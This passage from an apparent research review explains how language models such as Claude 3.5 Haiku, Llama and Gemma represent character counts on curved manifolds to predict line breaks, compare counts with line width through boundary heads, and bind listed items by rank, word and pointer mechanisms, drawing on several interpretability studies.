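T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats much of the Haiku analysis on open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. It measures how often a model's top prediction contains a newline where the line should break. The rate is 78 percent for Gemma-2-9B, 64 percent for Pythia-410m and 63 percent for Qwen3-8B, but only 12 to 20 percent for the GPT-2 models. GPT-2 XL is several times the size of Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the gap. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, particularly how much formatted text they contain.

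The next table gives the layer where a linear probe best predicts the character count, the probe's $R^2$ at that layer, and the share of variance among the mean vectors that the first three components explain.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
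| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

The models with high probe scores have smooth curves ordered by count, as Haiku does. But the count is never clearest in their first two layers, while in Haiku a probe is nearly perfect after layer 1. In most of these models, three components also capture about as much variance as six do in Haiku. Some of these differences may come from the texts, since T-Tech used one line width and Gurnee and colleagues used many. The Gemma 3 models, Gemma-3-4B most of all, are odd because they predict newlines well (64 to 75 percent accuracy) but the probe recovers the count poorly. A linear probe fits a number that grows steadily along one direction, so it could miss a count that the model stores mainly as a curve.

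T-Tech also examined public dictionaries for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The features that vary most with the character count often peak in the middle of the line. One in Llama, for example, peaks near 62 characters. In each model, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. The directions of the selected features reproduce the curve closely in Llama and Gemma 2, and less closely in GPT-2.

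Automatically generated descriptions of these features often failed to mention their role in counting. People can miss it too. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known counts. They had earlier tried to find the mechanism without features, by training probes and by patching (replacing activations and watching the effect), but made little progress because they didn't yet know which quantities to look for.

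Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, studied the same Llama model and also found the clearest count at layer 5, with 97 percent of the variance in three components. To test its effect on behaviour, they deleted those components, which greatly increased the distance between the model's line breaks and the correct ones at every width tested. Deleting three random directions had little or no effect.

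They then tested whether a cleaner curve would make the model better at breaking lines. They trained a small set of added weights only to move the counts at layer 5 closer to an ideal helix, with no training signal for where a line should end. For comparison, they trained another set in the usual way, on the correct newlines.

| Model | Average error, in characters | Fit of the counts to an ideal helix ($R^2$) |
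|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on correct newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained only on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

Training on the helix nearly halved the error, which is good evidence that the helix matters for the task. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, its error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying from either trained model gave the same result. Training on the helix must therefore have changed something else that the model needs. Copying activations from later layers recovered much of the improvement. Llama relies on the helix, but noise in the helix doesn't seem to be the main cause of its mistakes.

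Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a related curve in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The curve appears in the queries of three attention heads, tracks the current position in a string of random characters, and shows the same ringing.

Gurnee and colleagues traced individual counting heads in Haiku, but none of these replications does so. The evidence that several models store a count on a curve is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they compute it in the same way.

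### How the curve forms during training

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in artificial text with one fixed line width. In a rapid change during training, the curve for the character count formed and the line-break predictions became accurate at about the same time.

Deleting the directions that encode the character count had no effect early in training, but it harmed line-break predictions more and more as the curve took shape. This timing links the curve to line-break prediction more closely than a test on a finished model can.

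The weights show signs of what Chaudhari calls saddle escape. At a saddle point, the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls in a few, so training can stall until the weights move in one of those few. During the transition, the updates to the attention weights had low rank, meaning they changed the weights along only a few directions. The loss also briefly curved downwards in one direction. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition. With a fixed line width, a model can learn one cut-off and never has to infer the width from earlier lines, so training on varied text may proceed differently.

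### Rows and columns in tables

Models also track position in a table. Gurnee and colleagues gave 20 tables to Haiku in Markdown, a plain-text format that separates columns with "|". They found features that respond to these separators in particular rows or columns. In larger tables, the model represents row and column numbers along curves with ringing, as it does the character count.

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. Their probes identified a token's column with at least 98 percent accuracy and its row with 75 to 82 percent. In the middle and later layers, one component accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance among the column means, while reaching that share for the row means takes one to four components, depending on the model. Replacing a token's values along the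 top three directions with those of a token from another position greatly reduced the probes' accuracy. This shows where the information is, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models use it when writing a table.

They suggest that columns have the simpler geometry because a model can work out the column from the token itself. This is doubtful for the separators, which are the same character in every column. To tell the third separator from the fourth, a model has to count the earlier separators in the row, much as it has to count the characters before a word in the line.

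## How does the model detect that a line is nearly full?

A line of 42 characters is nearly full if the text is 50 characters wide, but not if it is 100 characters wide. To predict a newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to compare the character count at the current token with the line width. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the width at newline tokens, using features for the number of characters since the previous newline. Each of these features covers a range of lengths, and the ranges overlap, as they do for the count features.

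Comparing the current character count with the line width requires combining information from two tokens, which only attention heads can do. Gurnee and colleagues call the heads that make this comparison "boundary heads". A boundary head attends to the newline when the count is slightly below the width.

### Where the width comes from

The text does not give the line width. Each newline shows only that the last word fit and the next one did not. In the aluminum prompt, one line has 49 characters, and the following line begins with "the". Adding a space and "the" would have brought the line to 53 characters, so the limit is between 49 and 52. The second line has only 47 characters. A head that compared the count of 42 with this line alone would find 5 characters remaining instead of the true 8. The model might use the longest line so far or an average that favours recent lines, but Gurnee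 and colleagues leave this open.

Uncertainty about the line width probably explains many of the errors in Llama-3.1-8B. Todd and colleagues report that its line breaks miss by 32.9 characters when the text contains only one to three earlier lines, more than twice its overall average. This could partly explain why copying a cleaner count into the model helped so little, since a better count doesn't make up for a poor estimate of the width.

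The heads that measure the width can also serve other functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined one such head in Haiku on ordinary text. The head attends from a newline to an earlier newline, as expected. It also attends one token back in two other cases, from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer has split "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776.

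Feature pairs such as "776" at the query and "1" at the key seemed consistent with a head that handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. A list of feature pairs can therefore explain individual examples but miss the rule the head follows.

### Turning one curve to match the other

Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each character count and each line width up to 150, then compared the probes' directions. In the residual stream, each count's direction is most similar to that of the equal width, but they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 at best. They then passed the count directions through a boundary head's query matrix and the width directions through its key matrix. The best similarity rose to about 1, and count $i$ matched width $i + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$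 small and positive. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

The effect of this shift is easiest to calculate on a circle. Place count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$, both at distance 1 from the centre. If the head's weights turn the count by a further $\omega\varepsilon$, the dot product of the two points is

$$s = \cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\big).$$

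The score peaks when the character count $i$ is $\varepsilon$ below the line width $k$, so the head responds most strongly when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The score depends only on the difference $k - i$, so the same head works for any line width.

The table uses a made-up circle that completes a turn every 150 characters, with $\varepsilon = 8$. The last column shows what the score would be if the model stored each quantity as a single number and the head multiplied them.

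| Width | Count | Characters remaining | Score on the circle | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | 28 | 0.67 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | 1.00 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.94 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 42 | 58 | −0.50 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 92 | 8 | 1.00 | 9,200 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.94 | 10,000 |

The circle gives the same score at 8 characters remaining for both widths. The product only grows with the count, so it has no peak at any width. It also wrongly scores a line with 58 characters remaining higher than a full line in narrower text.

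### Is one dimension really too few?

Gurnee and colleagues use this argument to explain why the count needs several dimensions. It does rule out a peak, but a head can do more with a one-dimensional count than multiply it by the width, because the head can also use constants. With a query of $(i, 1)$ and a key of $(1, -k)$, the score is

$$s = i - k,$$

which is minus the number of characters remaining. If some other token always scored −8, the newline would overtake it once fewer than 8 characters remained. Head 2.2 of GPT-2 small relies on a steadily rising score in a similar way. This is only algebra, and nobody has reported such a head in Haiku, but it shows that one dimension would be enough for a threshold.

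A better argument for extra dimensions, suggested for GPT-2's helix, is that a curve keeps neighbouring points apart without very long vectors. After normalisation, the points on a straight line span an angle of at most 180 degrees, however long the line is.

The boundary head's method needs a single matrix that slides the whole curve along itself, moving every count forward by the same amount. Even in several dimensions, not every curve allows this. A curve made of several circles, each turning at its own speed, does, because the matrix can turn each circle by its own angle. Gurnee and colleagues tested how closely Haiku's curve fits that description. Circles capture at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components, which capture the most possible. The circles also don't account for the count becoming less precise along the line.

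One circle would not be enough to detect a nearly full line. In the example, where the text is 150 characters wide, an empty line and a full line both score 0.94 because they are a full turn apart. The peak is also broad, with the score still at 0.98 five characters away from it. T-Tech found a similar speed of rotation in Llama-3.1-8B, where the count completes a turn about every 155 characters in the first two components. Faster circles can sharpen the peak, and a direction along which the value grows steadily with the count can separate an empty line from a full one.

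### How a boundary head differs from a rotary previous-token head

The circle formula closely resembles the score of the rotary previous-token head. With $R = k - i$ for the characters remaining, the two scores in a single plane are

$$\cos\big(\omega(R - \varepsilon)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(g(\Delta - 1)\big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues do not make this comparison, which follows from setting the two formulas side by side.

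| | Boundary head | Rotary previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities compared | Character count and line width | Positions of two tokens |
| Where the model keeps them | In the residual stream | Nowhere in the stream |
| What makes the angle grow with position | Earlier heads, which learned to write the count | The architecture, at fixed speeds |
| What the head's own weights add | A turn of $\varepsilon$ characters | A turn of one token |
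| Can dictionary features represent the quantities? | Yes | No |

The boundary head has more in common with a GPT-2 head that reads the helix of position vectors, since both rotate a representation of position that is already in the residual stream. Under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, a boundary head is content-driven, because it reads position in the line from the content of the vectors. If one moved the newline's vector elsewhere in the text, the line width it encodes would move with it, and so would the head's attention.

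If Haiku uses rotary encoding, the rotation also applies to the boundary head. The newline is one token back at the start of a line and perhaps thirty back at the end of a long one. Over that distance, a plane that turns by 1 radian per token would make almost five full turns and ruin the match between count and width, while a plane that turns by 0.001 radians per token would barely change it. The match would therefore have to rely on slow planes, as other content matching does.

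### Why several heads share the work

A cosine is symmetric about its peak, so a head that peaks at 11 characters remaining responds equally at 5 and at 17. Its response also barely changes near the peak, where the curve is flat. The next table shows three invented heads on a circle where one full turn is 60 characters.

| Characters remaining | Peak at 5 | Peak at 11 | Peak at 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
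| 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 17 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The middle head doesn't distinguish 5 characters from 17, but either outer head does. Between 11 and 12 characters, each outer head changes by about 0.06 and the middle head by less than 0.01.

Gurnee and colleagues examined three boundary heads in one layer of Haiku and found that each head's output changes most over a different range of characters remaining in the line.

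| Head | Ranges where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| 1 | 10 to 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 15 |

On its own, head 0 gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. The flat top of its response presumably lies in the gap in its ranges, from 10 to 15.

Like the layer-0 counting heads, each boundary head produces outputs that lie almost along a straight line. For a given newline, a change in the count mainly changes how much attention the newline gets, which scales the same output vector up or down. The summed outputs of the three heads follow a two-dimensional curve, with the numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along it. Two components account for 92 percent of the variance in this sum.

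Haiku has sets of boundary heads in several layers, usually about three to a set. Two heads could in principle be enough to trace a two-dimensional curve, but a third may help because softmax limits the range over which each head is informative. Once nearly all or nearly none of a head's attention is on the newline, a further change in the attention score makes little difference to the head's output.

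The offsets in a set can also point in opposite directions. In one set that Gurnee and colleagues plot, the first head leaves equal counts and widths aligned, the second matches each count with a larger width, and the third with a smaller one. The third head's response would peak after the line has passed its limit, which shouldn't happen in properly wrapped text, but the rise before that point can still be informative.

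### Does the model use the result?

Two experiments suggest that the model uses its representation of the characters remaining in a line to predict newlines. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues removed the two-dimensional space that represents this count. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere.

The researchers then changed the model's representation of how many characters remained at the last token of the aluminum prompt, swapping average vectors as they had for the character count. The line actually has 8 characters left, while "aluminum" with its space and a full stop needs 10. The swap changed how strongly the model predicted a newline, although the text stayed the same.

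These results support the claim that later layers use the number of characters remaining. They are less direct evidence for the rotation, because neither experiment alters a boundary head's weights or the width stored at the newline. The evidence for the rotation comes from the probes, the head's matrices, and measurements of how the head's attention to the newline changes as the line fills. A more direct test would be to change only the stored width and check whether attention peaks at a correspondingly different count.

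### What QK attribution shows of a boundary head

Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism through features. Their first attribution graph had several edges from features at the previous newline to features that predict a newline. They used QK attribution to find out why heads attended to that newline. The top feature at the key was "the previous line was 40–60 characters long", and the top feature at the query was "the current character count is 35–50".

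This helps explain why the head attends there, because both quantities are in the residual stream and the dictionary has features for them. In the constructed rotary previous-token head, by contrast, the whole preference for offset 1 is in the bias–bias term.

We can still infer little about the offset $\varepsilon$ from this pair. The midpoint of the count's range is 42.5 and that of the width's range is 50, which suggests that the head responds when the count is below the width. But a count of 50 and a previous line of 40 would activate the same two features. Finding the offset requires measuring how the score changes across many pairs as the count and the width vary.

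Suppose there are ten width features to go with the ten count features. Describing one boundary head in full then takes 100 feature pairs, whereas on the circle a single number, $\varepsilon$, describes the same behaviour. Describing three heads takes 300 pairs. On any one prompt, about two features of each kind are active, so only about four pairs matter, and their sum approximates the smooth score fairly well. Someone who reads the attributions for a few prompts would see only a few of the pairs and could easily miss that they all come from one rotation.

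Gurnee and colleagues call this problem a "complexity tax". They think the features describe the computation accurately but in a needlessly complicated way, because a dictionary breaks a smooth curve into pieces, and the description must then list how the pieces interact. The geometric description also led them to predict, after finding one boundary head, that the model would need others to give the output its curvature, and they found those heads.

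However, early attempts to find the geometry without the features failed, partly because the researchers trained probes for a mixture of position and line width, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect to find the width only at newlines, and they began with probes that look for a quantity along a single direction. The features showed which quantities to separate and where to find them.

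The geometric approach also takes a lot of researchers' time and works best for known, ordered quantities, such as a character count. Gurnee and colleagues have no general method for finding such curves automatically. They relied on features alone for the parts of the circuit that handle word meaning.

### Have researchers found boundary heads in other models?

T-Tech and Todd et al. studied how open models represent the count, but neither group traced the heads that compare it with the width. Bassi and Tomar came closer by measuring how much each head "twists" the representation of an ordered quantity, such as the indentation of Python code. They calculated the distances between the average vectors for different values, before and after applying the head's query matrix. The twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances.

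For indentation, the highest twist score is 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.33 in Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3-4B's high-scoring heads also keep the indentation levels mostly in order, which Bassi and Tomar liken to the behaviour of Haiku's heads.

The twist score doesn't measure what a boundary head does, though. Rotating a curve doesn't change the distances between its points, so a head that rotated it perfectly would score 0. The offset in a boundary head comes from a difference between its query and key matrices, and the score uses only the query matrix. A high score shows that the head distorts the representation, which may be useful for some other reason. Finding boundary heads in these models would require comparing two quantities through both matrices, as Gurnee and colleagues did.

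### From characters remaining to a newline

When 8 characters remain on a line, whether to break it depends on the next word. About a third of the way through Haiku, the boundary heads activate features that don't depend on that word. Later in the model, other features combine the number of characters remaining with the next word.

The most influential feature in the aluminum graph is active when the next word would take the line past its limit. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a feature for being close to the boundary. It raises the probability of a newline and lowers the probability of "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the next word only just fits. Some features of both kinds also lower the probability of long tokens. This makes sense because, if the line continues, the next token must be short enough to fit.

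Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the geometry of this decision, about 90 percent of the way through the model. They calculated average activations for each number of characters remaining and each length of the next token. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular directions, like the axes of a graph. With $i$ characters remaining and a next token of length $j$, including its space, the line should break when

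$$j > i.$$

The paper gives the condition for a break as $i - j \ge 0$, but by its own definitions, with $i$ the characters remaining and $j$ the length of the next token, this is the condition for the token to fit. With 8 characters remaining, " aluminum" (length 9) falls on the side of the dividing line that calls for a break, and " tin" (length 4) falls on the side that fits. If the model wrote both numbers along the same direction with the same sign, only their sum would be readable. The model could not distinguish 8 remaining and a length of 9, which calls for a break, from 9 remaining and a length of 8, which does not.

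A flat plane in the model's activations separates tokens that should precede a newline from those that should not. Gurnee and colleagues derived this plane from average activations and tested it on individual tokens, where it predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91. This means that, given one random token of each kind, the plane ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time. Some errors occur because the plane uses only three dimensions. Others occur because the test uses the length of the token that actually came next, when Haiku may have predicted a different one.

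The plane doesn't explain the whole decision. A word may consist of several tokens, so the length of the first token doesn't determine whether the whole word fits. The model must also handle several possible words at once. Suppose it would give "aluminum" a probability of 0.6 and "tin" 0.3 without a width limit, and only "tin" fits. An ideal predictor would move the 0.6 to the newline and leave "tin" at 0.3. Gurnee and colleagues compared Haiku's predictions at the ends of lines with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and the two differed too much for Haiku to be doing this.

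Gurnee and colleagues also found features in Haiku that represent, at a newline, how many characters short of the limit the line stopped. This helps to predict the next word. If a line stops 8 characters short, the next word must have at least 8 letters, as "aluminum" does, because a shorter word would have fit on that line along with the space before it.

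## How do models retrieve items by their order in the context?

Besides counting characters to track a token's place in a line, a model can track an item's place in a list. Suppose a model reads "The key is in box D, the coin is in box K, the spoon is in box P, and the rope is in box W", and is then asked which box the spoon is in. To answer, it has to connect the spoon with box P, a step researchers call binding. It could find the word "spoon" and read off the box that goes with it. Experiments since 2023 show that models also rely on the order in which the pairs appear.

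Order is easy to confuse with two other things a model might store. The table shows the value each would have for the box label "P", counting every word and comma as one token.

| Stored at "P" | Text as written | "I see that" added in front | Another pair added in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Rank in the list | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Arbitrary tag | Same as "spoon" | Same as "spoon" | Same as "spoon" |

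Arbitrary tags only have to match within a pair and differ between pairs, so they could be unordered, like coloured stickers. The literature often calls a pair's rank (first, second and so on) its "position", which is easy to confuse with token position.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models tag paired items with binding IDs. On their account, the residual stream at "spoon" is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the pair's ID, and the stream at "P" is a similar sum with a matching ID vector. When a question mentions the spoon, the model retrieves the box whose ID matches.

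Their main test used LLaMA-30B and texts about two people, each living in the capital of a different country. To change the IDs without changing the words, they subtracted the first pair's vectors from the second's and averaged the difference over 500 texts. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should exchange the two IDs. In the boxes example, exchanging the IDs of D and K should make the model place the key in K. The table gives the share of questions that the model still answered according to the original text, after correcting for any general preference for one answer.

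| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Those of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Those of the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging both sets restores the matches, so the answers return to normal. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

Feng and Steinhardt also changed the apparent positions of tokens. All the models they studied use rotary encoding, so they could do this by giving a token's keys a different rotation, without altering its residual stream. If bindings depended on the rotation, swapping the apparent positions of the two people would swap the answers, but it changed the predictions very little. As a country's apparent position moved later, the country gradually became a slightly more likely answer, regardless of which person the question named. Feng and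 Steinhardt treat this as a general bias that might come from attention fading with distance.

This result rules out the possibility that token position, applied inside the attention score, links the members of each pair. It doesn't show that the IDs are arbitrary, because if the residual stream at "P" had encoded "third", that information would have moved with the vector too.

IDs taken from texts that name all the people before all the countries worked almost as well in the original task as its own IDs, with 87 percent accuracy compared with 88 percent. Chance was 33 percent because the texts had three pairs. Tokens have quite different positions in the two kinds of text, so the IDs can't simply be token positions. The ID vectors also form a continuous space, which points on a scale would need but separate labels would not. Sums and differences of known ID vectors work as new IDs if the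 IDs in a text are far enough apart, and the model confuses pairs whose IDs are close together.

Models do not use binding IDs for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model stored the answer's label and text at the same tokens, so it did not need a shared ID to connect them.

### Ordering IDs

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama-2-7B texts that list seven objects in seven boxes, followed by a question about what one box contains. They recorded the residual stream at the box's letter in the question across 1,000 texts and looked for the directions along which it varies most. In the middle layers, the box's rank in the list increases along one of these directions. They called this rank an ordering ID.

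To test whether the model uses this direction, they moved the activation along it in equal steps. In one text the boxes hold, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat, and the question is about the box with the coffee.

| Steps | Item that many places further on | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | coffee | coffee |
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
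| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

The answer "map" appears twice because each rank covers a range along the direction, and one more step stayed within that range. Over many texts, an item's score peaks when the number of steps roughly matches its rank. Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

They used two tests to separate rank from token position. One put filler text of various lengths before the list, which moves every token but doesn't change the ranks. The value along the direction correlated strongly with rank and hardly at all with filler length.

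In the other test, they repeated a pair so that boxes with different ranks stood at the same token position. For example, "the key is in box D, the key is in box D, the coin is in box K" puts K, the second distinct box, where the original list has P, the third. The direction still separated the ranks. Both boxes are in the third clause, so the model seems to count distinct pairs rather than clauses, although the evidence is a visual comparison of plots.

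Dai and colleagues also wrote texts that mention objects and boxes without putting any object in a box. The direction still gave an object and the box mentioned with it similar ranks, with a correlation only slightly lower than before. The direction therefore mainly records order of mention, which counts against the idea of a tag that exists only for binding.

These results replaced the abstract binding ID with a rank, which is more specific. But they come from the question rather than the list, and Dai and colleagues say they don't know what produces the direction or which circuit uses it.

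### When rank is not enough

In a list of two pairs, each pair is either first or last. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups of two or three items and found that rank is unreliable in the middle of the list. They concluded that models combine three ways of finding an answer, which work as follows for the question about the spoon.

- The positional mechanism stores the rank of the spoon's group, which is 3, and retrieves the box in the third group. Despite its name, it uses rank, not token position.
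- The lexical mechanism stores the word "spoon" and retrieves the box that is bound to it.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer itself, P, and retrieves P from wherever it stands in the list.

The causal mask explains why a model needs a pointer to an answer it has apparently already found. "P" comes after "spoon", so an attention head can copy "spoon" into the stream at "P", where a later search for "spoon" will find it. If the question is what box P contains, the answer is "spoon", but the stream at "spoon" can't contain anything about box P because the text mentions the box only later. But the stream at "P" can contain a pointer back to "spoon". When "P" appears again in the question, it picks up this pointer, and the last token uses it to find "spoon".

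To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B. For questions whose answer comes first in its group, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier copy in the list and to the token after that copy in layers 8 to 12. Accuracy fell to 6 percent. For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, accuracy stayed at 90 percent even when the word in the question could not attend to any item in the list, as expected, because the model can take the word "spoon" directly from the question.

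### Prompts that separate the three signals

In an ordinary question, all three mechanisms select the same box, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied the last token's residual stream from the second run into the first, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer. The example below follows their design.

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | key in D | key in P |
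| Pair 2 | coin in K | spoon in K |
| Pair 3 | spoon in P | coin in D |
| Pair 4 | rope in W | rope in W |
| Question | Which box is the rope in? | Which box is the coin in? |
| Normal answer | W | D |

The coin is in the third pair of the second prompt. If the copied stream encodes that rank, the model will answer P, the third box in the first prompt. If the stream encodes the word "coin", the model will answer K, and if it encodes a pointer to D, the model will answer D. An answer of W means the copying had no effect.

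The model could also answer D because the stream already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the team repeated the test with second prompts whose answer does not appear in the first. The model then did not give that answer, which is consistent with it having received a pointer to something absent from the list. When they copied the stream one layer later, the model did give the absent answer, so it can name an item outside the list.

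The study covers nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. It tests all nine on the boxes task and on a task about who played what music on which instrument. It tests two of them on all ten tasks, whose subjects include laboratory experiments, sports events and Python dictionaries.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominates for the first and last groups, but it accounts for only about 20 percent of Gemma-2-2B's answers for the middle groups. Many of the other answers come from groups close to the one indicated by the copied rank, so the model still has approximate rank information. The lexical mechanism contributes most when the answer is the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism contributes most when the answer is the first.

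The blurring gets worse as the list grows from 3 groups to 20. A longer list also has more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with neutral sentences until all were equally long. The results barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens.

Distance in tokens does matter when it is large enough. With 10,000 tokens of padding among the groups, almost no rank information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that together these changes might help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, which Urrutia and colleagues compared with the behaviour of slow rotation planes.

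### How well does a combination of the three predict behaviour?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_R\} .$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, with a width $\sigma$ that depends on the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises one group's score by a weight that depends on that group's place. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

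Invented weights show how this works for the pair of prompts above, where the mechanisms point to P, K and D.

| Box | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| K | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| P | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| W | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.09 |

K scores highest because it gets the lexical bonus and, being next to P, much of the positional score. If all three mechanisms pointed to P, as they would for an ordinary question about the spoon, P would have a probability of 0.93. A model can therefore retrieve items well by using an approximate rank to narrow the search and an exact word to pick out the item.

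The team fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B on the music task with 20 groups. They made 150 copying interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, and held back some combinations for testing. The next table shows the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities, from 0 to 1, for each position of the answer within its group.

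| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact rank | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred rank only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
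| Exact rank only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues present the exact-rank version as the prevailing view, but it does worse than assuming equal probabilities. The comparison is harsh because the exact-rank version gives every group but one a probability of zero. Blurred rank alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing for the blur, and the rest comes from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

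The paper's headline figure of 95 percent agreement is a similarity between averaged probabilities, not the share of individual answers that the formula gets right. An average spread over several neighbouring items could come from runs in which the model was unsure, or from runs in which it confidently chose a different neighbour each time. The formula was also tested on runs in which the three signals disagreed, which they would not do in ordinary use.

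### Finding rank and word inside the query–key score

The copying experiments show what information the last token carries, but not how a head compares that information with the list. Lee and colleagues studied this comparison in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They used a method called contrastive covariance to look for the parts of the queries and keys that make a head score one kind of match more highly.

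To find the part that concerns rank, one collects a query $q$, a key $k_+$ with the matching rank and a key $k_-$ with another rank. Over many examples, one averages the products of all their entries and subtracts:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb E\big[q\,k_+^\top\big] - \mathbb E\big[q\,k_-^\top\big] .$$

Suppose queries and keys have only two entries. The first is 1 or −1 depending on the rank, and the second is 1 or −1 depending on the object. Matching ranks give a product of 1 and different ranks a product of −1. If the objects match equally often in both sets of keys, their average product $c$ is the same in both, and

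$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & c \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Only the entry for rank remains. In a real head, rank may be spread over many entries, so the method applies a singular value decomposition, $\Delta C = U \Sigma V^\top$. The leading columns of $U$ span the subspace for rank in the queries, and the leading columns of $V$ span the one in the keys. The method keeps the fewest columns whose singular values account for 99 percent of the sum of all the squared singular values. In small trained heads with known variables, it recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough space to represent the variables separately.

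For the language models, Lee and colleagues used 3,000 prompts, each with nine objects in nine boxes. They took queries from the last token and keys from the box labels. They selected heads that attend to the correct box at least 30 percent of the time and found nine in Llama.

For rank, they always asked about the same object, varied its place in the list, and compared the correct box with the others. For the lexical part, they copied each prompt and changed the object in the correct box. The original box and its copy have the same rank and label, so only the object differs.

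The rank subspace usually has two or three dimensions and the lexical subspace nine or ten. Both numbers stop growing once the prompts include enough entities. This could help explain the blur that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, also in Llama-3.1-8B. If a longer list has to fit more ranks into the same two or three dimensions, neighbouring ranks will probably be harder to distinguish.

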